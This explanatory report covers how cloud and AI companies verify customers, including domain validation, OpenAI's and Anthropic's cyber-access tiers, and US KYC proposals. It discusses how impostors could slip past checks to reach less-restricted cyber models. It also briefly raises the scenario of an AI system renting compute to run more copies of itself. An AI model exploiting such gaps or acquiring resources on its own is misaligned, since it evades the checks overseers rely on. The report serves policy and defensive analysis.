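# Verifying the Customers of Cloud Compute and AI Models, and the Weaknesses of Domain Validation

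## What it means to verify a cloud or AI customer

Customer verification is how a company that rents out computing power, or sells access to an AI model, checks who its customers are. The practice comes from banking, where it is called know your customer (KYC). *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) explains that many countries require banks to vet customers and report suspicious transactions to fight money laundering and terrorism financing. Cloud companies sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means they rent out processors, storage and networks over the internet. AI developers sell access to models through websites and through APIs, which let a customer's own software send requests. Both kinds of company may serve customers their staff have never met. To identify them, a company can check identity documents, company records, payment details and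 control of an internet domain.

### One application, eight facts

Suppose a security firm called Northmere owns the domain northmere.example. One of its employees asks a cloud company for five hundred AI chips, and asks OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work that only specifically approved organisations can use. OpenAI considers factors including identity, risk and intended use when it reviews such requests. Between them, the two providers might want to know eight things.

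| Fact | Typical evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A real person is present | Government ID and a matching selfie | Whether the person has any tie to Northmere |
| The company exists | Legal name and number in an official register | Whether the applicant has any tie to it |
| The applicant may act for the company | Company documents naming the applicant, or confirmation from an officer | Who stands behind the company |
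| Who owns it | Ownership records, followed up to the last owner | Owners hidden behind a nominee or shell company |
| Where it is based | Registered address, billing address, network address | Where its owners and users are |
| Which nationality its users have | A passport for each user | Where those users are now |
| It controls the domain | A token that the applicant places at the domain | Any legal identity at all |
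| What it will do with the service | The applicant's own statement | Whether the statement is true |

A provider that has confirmed one row has confirmed that row only, and the gaps between rows are where impostors work.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), a US government standard, defines identity proofing as establishing a relationship between someone using an online service and a real-life person. Under the standard, only human beings count as persons, not organisations. If Northmere's employee shows a passport and passes a face match, the provider knows who is applying, but not whether Northmere employs them, let alone whether Northmere wants the chips.

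Business verification covers the organisation: the provider checks that it exists in official records and that the applicant may act for it. Many countries publish their company registers, so anyone can copy the name and number of a company that exists. Authority to act for the company is harder to show, and OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a help page, lists proof of it among the things OpenAI may request. OpenAI runs the business check and the identity check separately, and its advertisers currently need only the business check. For anyone verifying on behalf of an organisation, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists both the company's name, address and registration number and the representative's own photo ID. Even then, somebody has to check that the person represents the company, because people can present their own passports with a company's registration number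 without the company knowing.

Control of northmere.example does not establish that a company called Northmere exists, because anyone can register an unused domain for a few dollars a year, usually without showing identity papers. The check becomes informative when the provider already knows from another source whose domain it is. It then ties the account to a name with a history, and an impostor has to compromise the real firm's domain instead of registering a new one.

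A customer may also be owned by a company in another country. In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, barred organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places it does not serve, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. Companies from those places had been reaching its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Checking a subsidiary's registered address would not have revealed this, so the provider has to find the beneficial owner, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines as the entity that ultimately owns or controls the customer organisation.

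Nationality became a separate verification problem on 12 June 2026, when the US government applied export controls to two Anthropic models released three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, both inside the United States and abroad. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Customers also had to consider indirect use, because a foreign employee who never logged in to Claude might still reach it through an internal tool that calls the API. A passport from Northmere's applicant would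 establish that person's nationality, but not the nationality of colleagues using the same account.

### Why providers check at all

Which of these facts matter depends on what the provider is worried about. AI developers most readily cite misuse. IT Brew (2025) reported that when OpenAI introduced verification for organisations in April 2025, it blamed a small minority of developers who deliberately misused its API. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the measure a "baby step" in the same article. A year later, OpenAI relied on verification much more. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. This makes a false identity more valuable, because whoever passes the check gets a more permissive model.

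Export controls require checks on a customer's ownership, location and nationality. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies can still rent them. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. Such rentals were legal under US law when Tan wrote in May 2026. If Congress or the Commerce Department restricts them, providers will have to distinguish Chinese renters from others. Tan expects this to be difficult because shell companies can obscure the beneficial owner, and a virtual private network (VPN), which relays a user's traffic through another location, can mask the network address. A VPN subscription costs a few dollars a month, so a network address is weak evidence of a customer's location.

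Fraud is an older and more commercial concern. A cloud company that bills after use can lose a lot of money to a customer with a stolen card. Heim and colleagues list fraud detection among the reasons compute providers already collect names, card details, network addresses and device identifiers, but caution that customers can spoof much of this information.

Verification can also make it harder for a banned customer to return. A customer identified only by an email address can get a new one for free. OpenAI allows an individual to verify only one account or organisation, so a ban should apply to the person rather than the address. The customer could still return, but would need to forge an identity or find someone else willing to lend their face and passport.

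### Signing up, signing in and using the service

All the evidence in the table describes the customer at the time the provider collects it. Afterwards, the provider depends on two other activities, authentication and monitoring, and it can do well at one of the three while failing at the others.

Identity proofing happens at sign-up, or when a customer asks for something more sensitive. Temoshok and colleagues divide it into three steps:

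- Resolution: collect enough information to single out one individual.
- Validation: confirm that the documents and details are genuine and accurate.
- Verification: confirm that the documents belong to the applicant.

A stolen passport can pass validation because the document is real, but it should fail verification because the thief's face does not match the photograph.

The standard also sets three levels of assurance, which roughly reflect how much effort an attacker needs. Level 1 aims to stop automated mass sign-ups and invented identities. Level 2 adds protection against basic forgery and stolen documents. Level 3 targets advanced forgery. It requires a trained agent to deal with the applicant at a controlled site and collect at least one biometric characteristic, such as a facial image, so a customer who signs up at home with a phone camera cannot reach it. The standard does not address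 whether the person should get the service at any level.

Authentication happens at each later sign-in. NIST's *Glossary* defines it as proving possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a hardware key, that belongs to the account. This links the person signing in to the account but adds no evidence of who the account holder is. Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security researchers, treats authentication and identity verification separately. Individual members must have at least one approved hardware key, and OpenAI can suspend the access of a member without one, even if that member remains identity-verified. It is more dangerous when someone who was never verified can authenticate, such as a thief who takes over a verified account or an outsider to whom Northmere's employee lends an API key. Both gain access through a check that somebody else passed. OpenAI's terms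 for Daybreak forbid resale and access for third parties, but a passport check at sign-up cannot enforce that.

Monitoring looks at what the customer does, and some of this evidence is much harder to fake. Heim and colleagues observe that providers already record, for billing, which hardware a customer has and for how long, and that customers can hardly alter these records. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations for AI training runs. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days to reach it. On the same assumptions, Northmere's five hundred chips would take almost thirty years. So the cloud company can use its billing records to rule out a training run of that size on its own hardware, without relying on Northmere's application.

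Monitoring cannot rule out that Northmere has rented chips elsewhere or under other names. Heim and colleagues point out that a developer could split one training run across several providers or accounts, and that measuring the whole run requires knowing that the accounts belong to the same customer. Monitoring therefore still depends on verifying identity. It also gives little detail, because cloud providers do not normally inspect a customer's code or data. A company that serves a model can inspect the requests themselves, and OpenAI still blocks some requests from approved Daybreak customers or redirects them to another model.

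### How a request finds its server

A domain check depends on the internet's own machinery for finding things, so the later sections need a little of it.

When someone opens northmere.example, their computer first looks up the server's numeric address in DNS, the system that translates domain names into addresses. The lookup might return 203.0.113.10. Whoever manages the domain publishes its DNS records on machines called name servers. These can include TXT records, which hold almost any text, including a token that a provider has asked for.

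The computer then has to get its request to that address. The internet consists of many separately run networks, known as autonomous systems, which belong to internet providers, cloud companies, universities and other organizations. These networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. They announce them in prefixes, which are blocks of addresses that share their leading binary digits. An address in IPv4, the older and still common type, has 32 binary digits. In the prefix 203.0.113.0/24, the number after the slash means that the first 24 are fixed, which leaves 8 free and makes a block of 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, addresses. A /23 fixes one fewer digit, so it is twice as large.

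When prefixes overlap, routers, the machines that forward traffic, follow the most specific one. For example, one network might announce 203.0.112.0/23 and another 203.0.113.0/24, both of which contain Northmere's server. A router that has received both announcements sends the request to the network with the /24. If two networks announce the same prefix, each router uses other criteria, such as path length, so different parts of the internet may send the same request to different places. According to Cloudflare (2019), a company that carries traffic for many websites, a /24 is the smallest IPv4 block that networks will route globally. BGP has no built-in way to check whether a network is entitled to the prefix it announces. A false announcement that draws in someone else's traffic is called a BGP hijack.

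A browser can reach a server without knowing whose it is, and certificates partly solve this problem. A certificate is a digital document that ties a domain name to a public key, a number that anyone may know. The matching private key stays on the server. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate, and a browser that trusts the CA can then confirm that the server it has reached holds the private key for that name.

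Before signing, the CA must check that the applicant has a right to the name. In domain-control validation, it asks the applicant to change something at the domain, such as a file on the web server, a DNS record or a mailbox. An intruder who has broken into the web server could also place the file, so Cloudflare overstates the test when it describes it as proving ownership. Cloud and AI companies can use the same test on customers. Google, for example, asks domain holders to publish a token in a TXT record. Whoever runs the test finds the domain as any other visitor does, by looking up the name in DNS and sending packets along whatever route BGP provides at that moment.

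## What cloud and AI companies ask customers to prove

OpenAI and Anthropic check an account holder's identity only when the holder wants something sensitive or the company has doubts about the account. Both companies publish instructions for applicants, which show what Northmere's employee would have to produce and what they could leave out.

### OpenAI's organization verification

OpenAI may require business verification, identity verification or both before it gives access to certain models, features or programmes. For business verification, Northmere would give its legal name exactly as it appears in official records, a current address and contact details, and information about its activities or how it plans to use OpenAI's services. OpenAI can also request a tax or registration number, official business documents and proof that the applicant is authorised to act for the firm. It may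 then compare this information with registration or tax records, verify the documents and screen the firm for compliance problems and other risks.

An impostor can copy the name, address and number from a public register, so the check is much weaker if OpenAI does not ask for that proof of authority.

To verify their identity with OpenAI, applicants photograph an original government ID from a supported country and, if OpenAI asks, take a selfie. The ID must be valid and show a full name, a date of birth and a clear portrait. OpenAI refuses student cards, company badges, photocopies, screenshots, scans and official digital IDs such as mobile driving licences. Requiring a physical ID is meant to stop people who have only a picture of somebody else's passport. But OpenAI still receives only a picture, so its software has to determine whether the applicant photographed a physical ID. If OpenAI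 doesn't ask for a selfie, a stolen passport could pass.

OpenAI limits each person to one verified account or organisation and may block people who try to exceed that limit. When the check began in April 2025, one ID could verify a new organisation every 90 days. The current limit makes it harder to set up many shell customers, since each needs a different person's face and passport, but it also makes verification harder for an honest founder with two companies.

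An applicant who fails OpenAI's verification keeps whatever access they already had. Support staff cannot override or explain the decision, and approval for one product may not carry over to another.

OpenAI has also screened people who never uploaded an ID. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported in 2025 that the company used Persona, an identity-verification vendor, to check new sign-ups against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists. Such screening relies on details users supply, so by itself it mostly catches people who sign up under their real names.

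### Anthropic's checks through Persona

Anthropic also uses Persona, and describes three occasions for a check: when a customer tries to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", and as part of other safety or compliance measures. These categories are too broad for a customer to tell whether to expect a request. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that, under a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic can ask for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry. A company spokesperson said that this applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal.

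Anthropic accepts much the same documents as OpenAI. It requires the physical ID in hand and refuses copies, digital IDs, employee badges and temporary paper documents. The two companies differ more in how they handle failed checks. Anthropic gives applicants several attempts and then a form to contact its staff, whereas OpenAI lets rejected applicants retry or appeal only where the notice or product offers it.

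Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic is the data controller, which means it decides how Persona may use the data and how long Persona keeps it. Anthropic's staff can open the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but the company does not copy or store the images itself. It has also ruled out training its models on them. This keeps passports off Anthropic's systems, but because both companies rely on Persona, a forgery technique that worked against Persona might work at both.

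Neither company lists control of a domain among its identity requirements, so Northmere's employee could pass both checks without ever touching northmere.example.

### What a domain check grants

AI companies run domain checks mainly to decide who may manage the accounts of people with email addresses at the domain. The main use is single sign-on (SSO), which lets employees log in to many services through an identity provider, a system their employer runs.

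To verify a domain with OpenAI, an administrator copies a value into a TXT record, and OpenAI looks it up in public DNS. Each attempt has to succeed within seven days, but a completed verification never expires. The check applies to one exact domain, so Northmere would have to separately verify each subdomain it uses for email. Generally, only one tenant (OpenAI's term for the unit that holds a customer's shared identity settings) can verify a given domain.

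Verifying a domain with OpenAI makes single sign-on (SSO) possible and can support a public profile for someone who builds custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. It does not by itself turn on SSO or give anyone access to a ChatGPT workspace, an API organisation or an advertising account. In June 2026 OpenAI still required a verified domain to publish a custom GPT in its store. The domain showed users which website was behind the GPT, but not which legal entity.

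OpenAI handles domain claiming separately. Customers must request it through support or an account manager, and OpenAI allows it only for approved uses. Claiming a domain also has an odd side effect for security researchers, described below.

The other AI companies use the check in similar ways:

- Anthropic lets the holder of a verified domain stop people from creating new Claude organisations, including personal accounts, with addresses at that domain.
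- Mistral AI, a French developer, requires a TXT record before a customer can turn on SSO or authentication by email domain.

Cloud companies that host websites also run domain checks when a customer wants to point its own domain name to a site on the company's servers.

Passing one of these checks can affect people who had no part in it. On the API platform, OpenAI turns off password login for every user at a domain once somebody has verified the domain and enabled SSO. An impostor who verified northmere.example could therefore at least lock out Northmere's developers. This adds little risk if the impostor has lasting control of the domain's DNS, because they could already redirect its email and collect the password resets. The greater concern is an attacker who controls the domain for only a few minutes. OpenAI's verification does not expire, so that attacker could remain verified after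 losing control of the domain.

In 2025 Anthropic, like Cloudflare, described the domain check as proof of ownership. The same instructions told customers to put the DNS record under the label _acme-challenge, which certificate authorities use for their automated DNS checks. Anthropic's *Setting up Single Sign-On on the Enterprise plan* names an outside company, WorkOS, as its domain verification provider. Passport checks are also outsourced, to Persona.

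### OpenAI's access programme for security work

Customers face the most demanding checks when they want models that will help with hacking. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the same skills serve attackers and defenders, so the risk depends on the user as well as the model. OpenAI wanted to avoid deciding arbitrarily who may defend themselves, so it preferred objective criteria, such as KYC and identity verification, that it could automate over time.

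An individual applicant must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, Persona verifies the applicant's identity using a government ID, KYC checks and other signals such as device health.

OpenAI then requires individual members of Daybreak to use a hardware passkey, which makes their accounts hard to steal. A passkey is a private key that signs a challenge from the website at each login. It works only with the site where the user registered it, so a fake login page gets nothing it can reuse. OpenAI does not accept passkeys stored in a phone or password manager for this purpose, because these may copy them between devices. The key must be stored on a certified physical device that cannot export it, and the device must send signed information about its model when the user registers it. OpenAI's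 software can check that information, so this is one requirement that does not depend on the applicant's word.

Strong logins are of little use if a thief can reset them by email, so members must turn on a setting that disables passwords, emailed and texted login codes, and recovery by email or text message. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains that a user who has lost their other sign-in methods needs a recovery key and must then wait 48 hours. Support staff cannot bypass these requirements, and a user who also loses the recovery key may lose the account permanently.

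In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced that individual members would need the login setting from 1 June, while organisations could instead attest that their own SSO resisted phishing. OpenAI later required the physical key as well, first by 1 September, and then extended the deadline to 1 October for existing members. Members who lose access because they switched these protections off must verify their identity again.

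These measures force an attacker to steal a device, rather than a password, to take over a verified account. They do much less to stop a verified person who is willing to hand the device over.

The rules for individuals also conflict with the domain checks. Accounts at a verified and claimed domain cannot turn on Advanced Account Security, so if Northmere has claimed northmere.example, its employee cannot join as an individual with a work account and has to go through the company.

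For companies, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer route:

1. The organisation completes an intake form, which one of its administrators has to submit.
2. Persona emails the contact on the form and asks for a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate counterpart of KYC.
3. OpenAI carries out its own checks of eligibility and suitability.
4. OpenAI decides between two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced testing, or approves both.

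The applicant chooses who receives Persona's email, so the email alone does not independently link the applicant to the company. That link has to come from the records and documents that follow, or from what OpenAI already knows about the customer. OpenAI warns that no purchase, however large, guarantees approval.

Domain control reappears at the upper tier as part of setting up SSO. OpenAI requires organisations that use Daybreak Red to use SSO, and its instructions from June 2026 required a verified domain for SSO. An organisation that sets up SSO in this way therefore passes a domain check, but the check helps secure its logins and comes after OpenAI has decided who the organisation is. For GPT-6 Cyber, the model that Northmere wants, OpenAI also by default accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list. A thief who copied Northmere's API key would then also have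 to send requests from Northmere's own network.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with the Daybreak Blue access tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which customers can use only with the Daybreak Red tier, completed 95.0%. Blue removes an outer layer of screening, but Sol itself still refuses most of these requests. The jump at Red comes from a different model that OpenAI trained to refuse less, so the test does not isolate the effect of the access tier. An impostor who obtained Red access would still be able to use that model.

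### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic merged two earlier access schemes on 6 October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Under the first, Project Glasswing, organisations that secure critical software could use the Claude Mythos models. The second let vetted security teams use other Claude models with fewer restrictions. The merged programme has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out.

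| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks on systems and tools for them | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
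| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Everyone goes through the identity check described above, with business verification for organisations. Applicants describe their security work, and organisations also attest that they have certain controls. For Defense Access, these controls are multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and new API keys at least every seven days.

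Red Team Access requires much more evidence, most of which takes time to build up. A security testing firm can show a professional accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a client reference or redacted report from the past year. A company's in-house team has to document its security programme, for example with an audit certificate, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

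A track record is better evidence than a registration number because an impostor cannot produce one quickly. The requirement that a firm be at least a year old is probably the weakest part, since formation agents sell dormant companies older than that. A vulnerability credit or an accreditation is harder to buy, although an impostor might claim one by posing as the firm that earned it. Anthropic asks for links it can check independently, such as a public registry, and usually rejects screenshots and LinkedIn profiles. The name on the evidence must match the applicant. For some items, Anthropic accepts a firm's own website. A domain check would be informative there, because a page on northmere.example can show what Northmere does but not that the applicant is Northmere.

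Anthropic asks organisations that have their own email domain to apply from an account on that domain, and the two upper tiers require company-domain accounts. Such an account suggests that the applicant can use a mailbox at the domain, but so can a junior employee or a thief with a stolen email password.

Passing the identity check does not guarantee a place in the programme. An earlier version of the instructions, also from October 2026, lists other grounds for refusing an organisation, including the risk that somebody could divert the model's capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Its reviewers therefore have to consider who will benefit from the applicant's work, which a passport does little to show.

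#### Logins and API keys

Anyone who copies an API key can send requests as the customer. Replacing the key every seven days limits how long a stolen copy is useful. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived keys for Defense Access and will also require authentication that resists phishing. It recommends a method from its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026), in which a customer's software gets short-lived credentials through the customer's own identity provider.

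The rule on API keys is less clear for the upper tiers. In its list of security controls, Anthropic tells Red Team and Specialized applicants to replace keys every seven days, but its setup instructions require them to turn API keys off altogether.

Anthropic's developer console enforces some of these rules automatically. Access stays off in any workspace that does not meet the requirements. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in one of the upper tiers, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Other requirements for the upper tiers, such as background checks on staff and company control of their devices, rest on the applicant's attestation, which an impostor could give just as easily.

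#### What approval unlocks

Anthropic tested the effect of the tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. The model made five attempts at each challenge under each setting, or 50 trials per setting. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* gives the results:

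| Setting | Trials that the safeguards blocked | Trials that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the programme | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that Opus 5.5 succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, nearly the same as the 68% (34 out of 50) with Red Team Access. On these challenges, customers approved for Red Team Access therefore got the model's full capability. There were only ten challenges, so the exact percentages could easily shift with a different set, but the small sample alone can't explain the gap between 4 successes and 34.

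The gap also shows roughly how much capability an impostor could gain with a false identity. Someone who passes the identity check with a borrowed passport and a plausible description of their work might obtain Defense Access, though Help Net Security notes that individual researchers are expected to have a record of reporting vulnerabilities. In the test, that tier raised the success rate from zero to 8%. To reach 68%, an impostor would need the accreditations, references and history required for Red Team Access. Anthropic requires the evidence that is hardest to invent for the largest increase in capability, which seems sensible.

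The test measured how the safeguards behave once Anthropic has set the tier. It included no impostors, so it does not measure how often the wrong applicant gets a tier.

### What a cloud account adds

Ordinary cloud sign-up requires less proof. Opening an account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud has generally taken an email address and a payment method, which show that the bill will probably get paid but little else about the customer. Google Cloud is phasing in mandatory multi-factor authentication for all customers, which makes accounts harder to steal but doesn't establish who opened them. A fraudster who opened an account with a stolen card can also register a second factor.

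Many customers reach Claude through one of these clouds instead of through Anthropic. When such a customer applies to the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic needs to know that the cloud account really is the applicant's, and its test works much like domain-control validation. The applicant has to change something that only an administrator should be able to change:

- **AWS:** enter the 12-digit account ID and create a special role, a set of permissions, inside the account.
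- **Google Cloud:** enter the project ID and run a command that Anthropic supplies.
- **Azure:** deploy a Claude model first, then enter the subscription and directory IDs and run the commands.

The result shows administrative control of the account but nothing about the company behind it, so Anthropic also runs its identity and business checks. OpenAI doesn't rely on a cloud account alone either. Customers who come through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for using AI models, still need OpenAI's approval for Daybreak.

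An intermediary also makes later monitoring harder. OpenAI warned in April 2026 that on third-party platforms it may know less about who the user is and what a request is for. Anthropic's programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Bedrock does not yet support this, so only customers with a data-retention exemption can use the programme there.

Verification differs between chips and models for a practical reason. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that customers who train large models are few, identifiable and committed to long jobs, whereas a company that serves a model receives huge numbers of small requests, often from software. A cloud company could have someone phone Northmere about its five hundred chips, but OpenAI cannot phone anyone about a single API call, so it has to verify the account once and trust the login after that.

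### Where the companies' documents run out

Published requirements are good evidence of what an honest applicant will be asked to prove, but much weaker evidence of what a dishonest one can get past. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting instructions for Daybreak, the company found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual accounts it affected and told their holders to apply again. The instructions do not give the number of accounts or describe the fault, which nobody could have found by reading the requirements.

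OpenAI expects its added identity and use-case checks, combined with its other safeguards, to reduce the risk of misuse substantially but not to prevent all of it, according to *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of its application form. That may well be right, but the form does not give the figures needed to judge it, such as how often Persona accepts a good forgery and how often reviewers follow up doubtful claims of authority.

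## What laws and policy proposals require of compute providers

The checks at OpenAI and Anthropic are largely company policy, so the companies can change them at any time. Lawmakers have paid more attention to the companies that rent out chips, especially in the United States, where most of the large cloud providers are based.

### The case for a KYC law

In 2023, US law did not require American cloud companies to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim (2023) argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the government should require this. One of their concerns was that Chinese companies could rent chips that US export controls stopped them from buying. A bill before Congress that July would have banned such rentals.

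Egan and Heim opposed a ban because renting gives the US government more control than selling does. Once a chip leaves the country, the seller cannot take it back or decide how the buyer uses it, and a buyer can combine chips from many small purchases into one large cluster. A cloud company knows how much computing each customer uses and can cut a customer off at any time. But it may not reliably know who each customer is, and KYC is supposed to fill that gap.

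The scheme would cover "compute providers", meaning anyone who gives others access to computing power. Most of these are cloud companies, but Egan and Heim said the scheme could also include hardware sellers and technology companies that train models on their own chips. Otherwise, it would miss developers with their own data centres, who don't need a cloud company. Heim and colleagues later argued more firmly that an AI company should not be able to avoid the rules by classifying its computing as internal use.

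Only customers above a threshold would face the checks. Egan and Heim define it by the total number of arithmetic operations a customer uses, which a provider can estimate from the bill:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × operations per chip per second

The first two numbers are billing data. The third depends on how efficiently the customer's software runs. Heim and colleagues estimate that 60,000 H100 chips would need 90 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which implies about 2.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per chip per second, roughly a fifth of the H100's rated speed with 16-bit numbers. A provider that uses the rated speed instead gets an upper limit on the customer's total operations, which can show that a customer stayed below the threshold but not that a customer crossed it.

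Egan and Heim wanted the government to review the threshold regularly with the industry. They noted that the computing used to train AI models had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, so a limit that catches only the largest developers one year may catch many ordinary ones a few years later. Better training methods create the opposite problem, because they let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay under the limit.

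Above the threshold, a provider would have to collect identifying information, run fraud detection and keep records. It would have to report customers that match "high-risk" profiles supplied by the government, and the government could order it to refuse service to particular entities. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to confirm that each customer is a legitimate legal entity, partly in case an AI system tries to rent its own computing power, for example to run more copies of itself.

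Egan and Heim's proposal covers the computing used to develop models. It leaves out the computing used to run finished models, although they thought overseeing that might be useful later. A customer could therefore rent thousands of chips to run a model that somebody else had trained without coming under the scheme.

### What providers already hold

A year later, Heim and colleagues examined how much of this work providers could do with the data they already have. They compared cloud companies to airlines, which governments already require to check passengers' identities, keep records, and refuse boarding in some cases. A compute provider could similarly keep records of large customers, verify what those customers tell regulators, and cut off any that break the rules. It could also protect the models on its servers from theft.

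The most important facts about a customer's work for these purposes are whether the customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing the work has used. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably establish both from billing data and basic technical measurements, without reading the customer's code. A regulator might also want to know what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, but providers cannot currently verify either without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield a customer's work even from the provider, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

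This is an argument about feasibility, and the paper lists making workload classification hard to evade among the problems still to solve. A customer may want to disguise a training run as another kind of workload.

Customers can also falsify their names far more easily than the number of chip-hours they use. If a law only required providers to keep the data they already collect, the records would show accurately how much computing each customer used, but the company named in them might not exist.

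### Objections to the scheme

Some customers will object that the scheme exposes confidential business information. If a provider reports that a start-up has rented 20,000 chips for three months, the government and anyone else who obtains the report can infer roughly what the start-up is building. Heim and colleagues reply that the reports need only a few high-level facts which the provider already knows. This is true of usage data but less so of ownership, because providers do not need to know a customer's ultimate owner to bill them, so they would have to start collecting new and sometimes sensitive information. Detecting a training run split across several clouds would also require competing providers to share information about their customers. Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance on how providers could do this without breaking antitrust law.

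Concerns about cost are easier to answer, provided the threshold stays high. Heim and colleagues have in mind customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thorough check of the company's ownership adds very little to a bill of that size. The same check would be excessive for someone renting one server to host a family website.

Foreign governments may dislike the reach of an American scheme, and their ministries might hesitate to use a US cloud company that has to report its largest customers to Washington. Data about one customer may also be stored in several countries with different privacy laws. Heim and colleagues propose international agreement and privacy-preserving standards written by the industry, but they concede that winning broad support needs more research. Their reply is fairly weak because it depends on agreement that other governments have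 not yet given.

Customers could also move to providers in other countries. Egan and Heim themselves raised this objection to a ban on renting compute to Chinese customers. They expected American companies to lose market share while China built its own capacity or found other suppliers. They thought a lighter scheme would drive away fewer customers, and that similar rules in other countries would leave customers fewer alternatives. The United States has since tried another approach, attaching the duty to American chips wherever they are.

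### The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal

US efforts to identify cloud customers began as a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which, according to LexBlog, told the Commerce Department to write identification and record-keeping rules for US providers of IaaS with foreign customers. It also told the department to restrict dealings with foreign countries or persons found using those services for serious cyberattacks. The order itself did not require providers to check customers, because Commerce first had to write the rules.

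Commerce took three years to publish a proposed rule, which came out on 29 January 2024. By then President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which added a concern about foreign customers training powerful AI models. Blank Rome's *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule* (2024) describes the proposal as carrying out both orders. The rule would have required US providers to keep a written Customer Identification Program, and *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) adds that American resellers would have needed one too.

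According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, providers would have had to collect at least a foreign customer's physical address, email addresses, telephone numbers, means of payment and network addresses. They would then have had to verify the identity of every foreign person who obtained an account, and of customers with a foreign beneficial owner.

A duty that applies only to foreign customers still affects every customer, because the provider has to find out who is foreign. If the provider relies on customers' own answers, a foreign hacker can enter an address in Ohio. Checking those answers means asking Americans for evidence too.

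The proposal was also far broader than the scheme Egan and Heim had in mind. Its identity checks would have applied regardless of how much computing a customer used, so the argument that only a few rich customers would bear the cost no longer held. Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the definition of IaaS covered content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors, as well as proxy and DNS services. Providers would also have faced internal and outside audits and needed government approval for their identification programmes.

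Comments closed on 29 April 2024, but Commerce appears never to have finished the rule, so the proposal is not binding. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which removed the basis for the part on AI training. The identification part rests on the order from Trump's first term, so the department could presumably still complete it.

### How rented chips became an export-control matter

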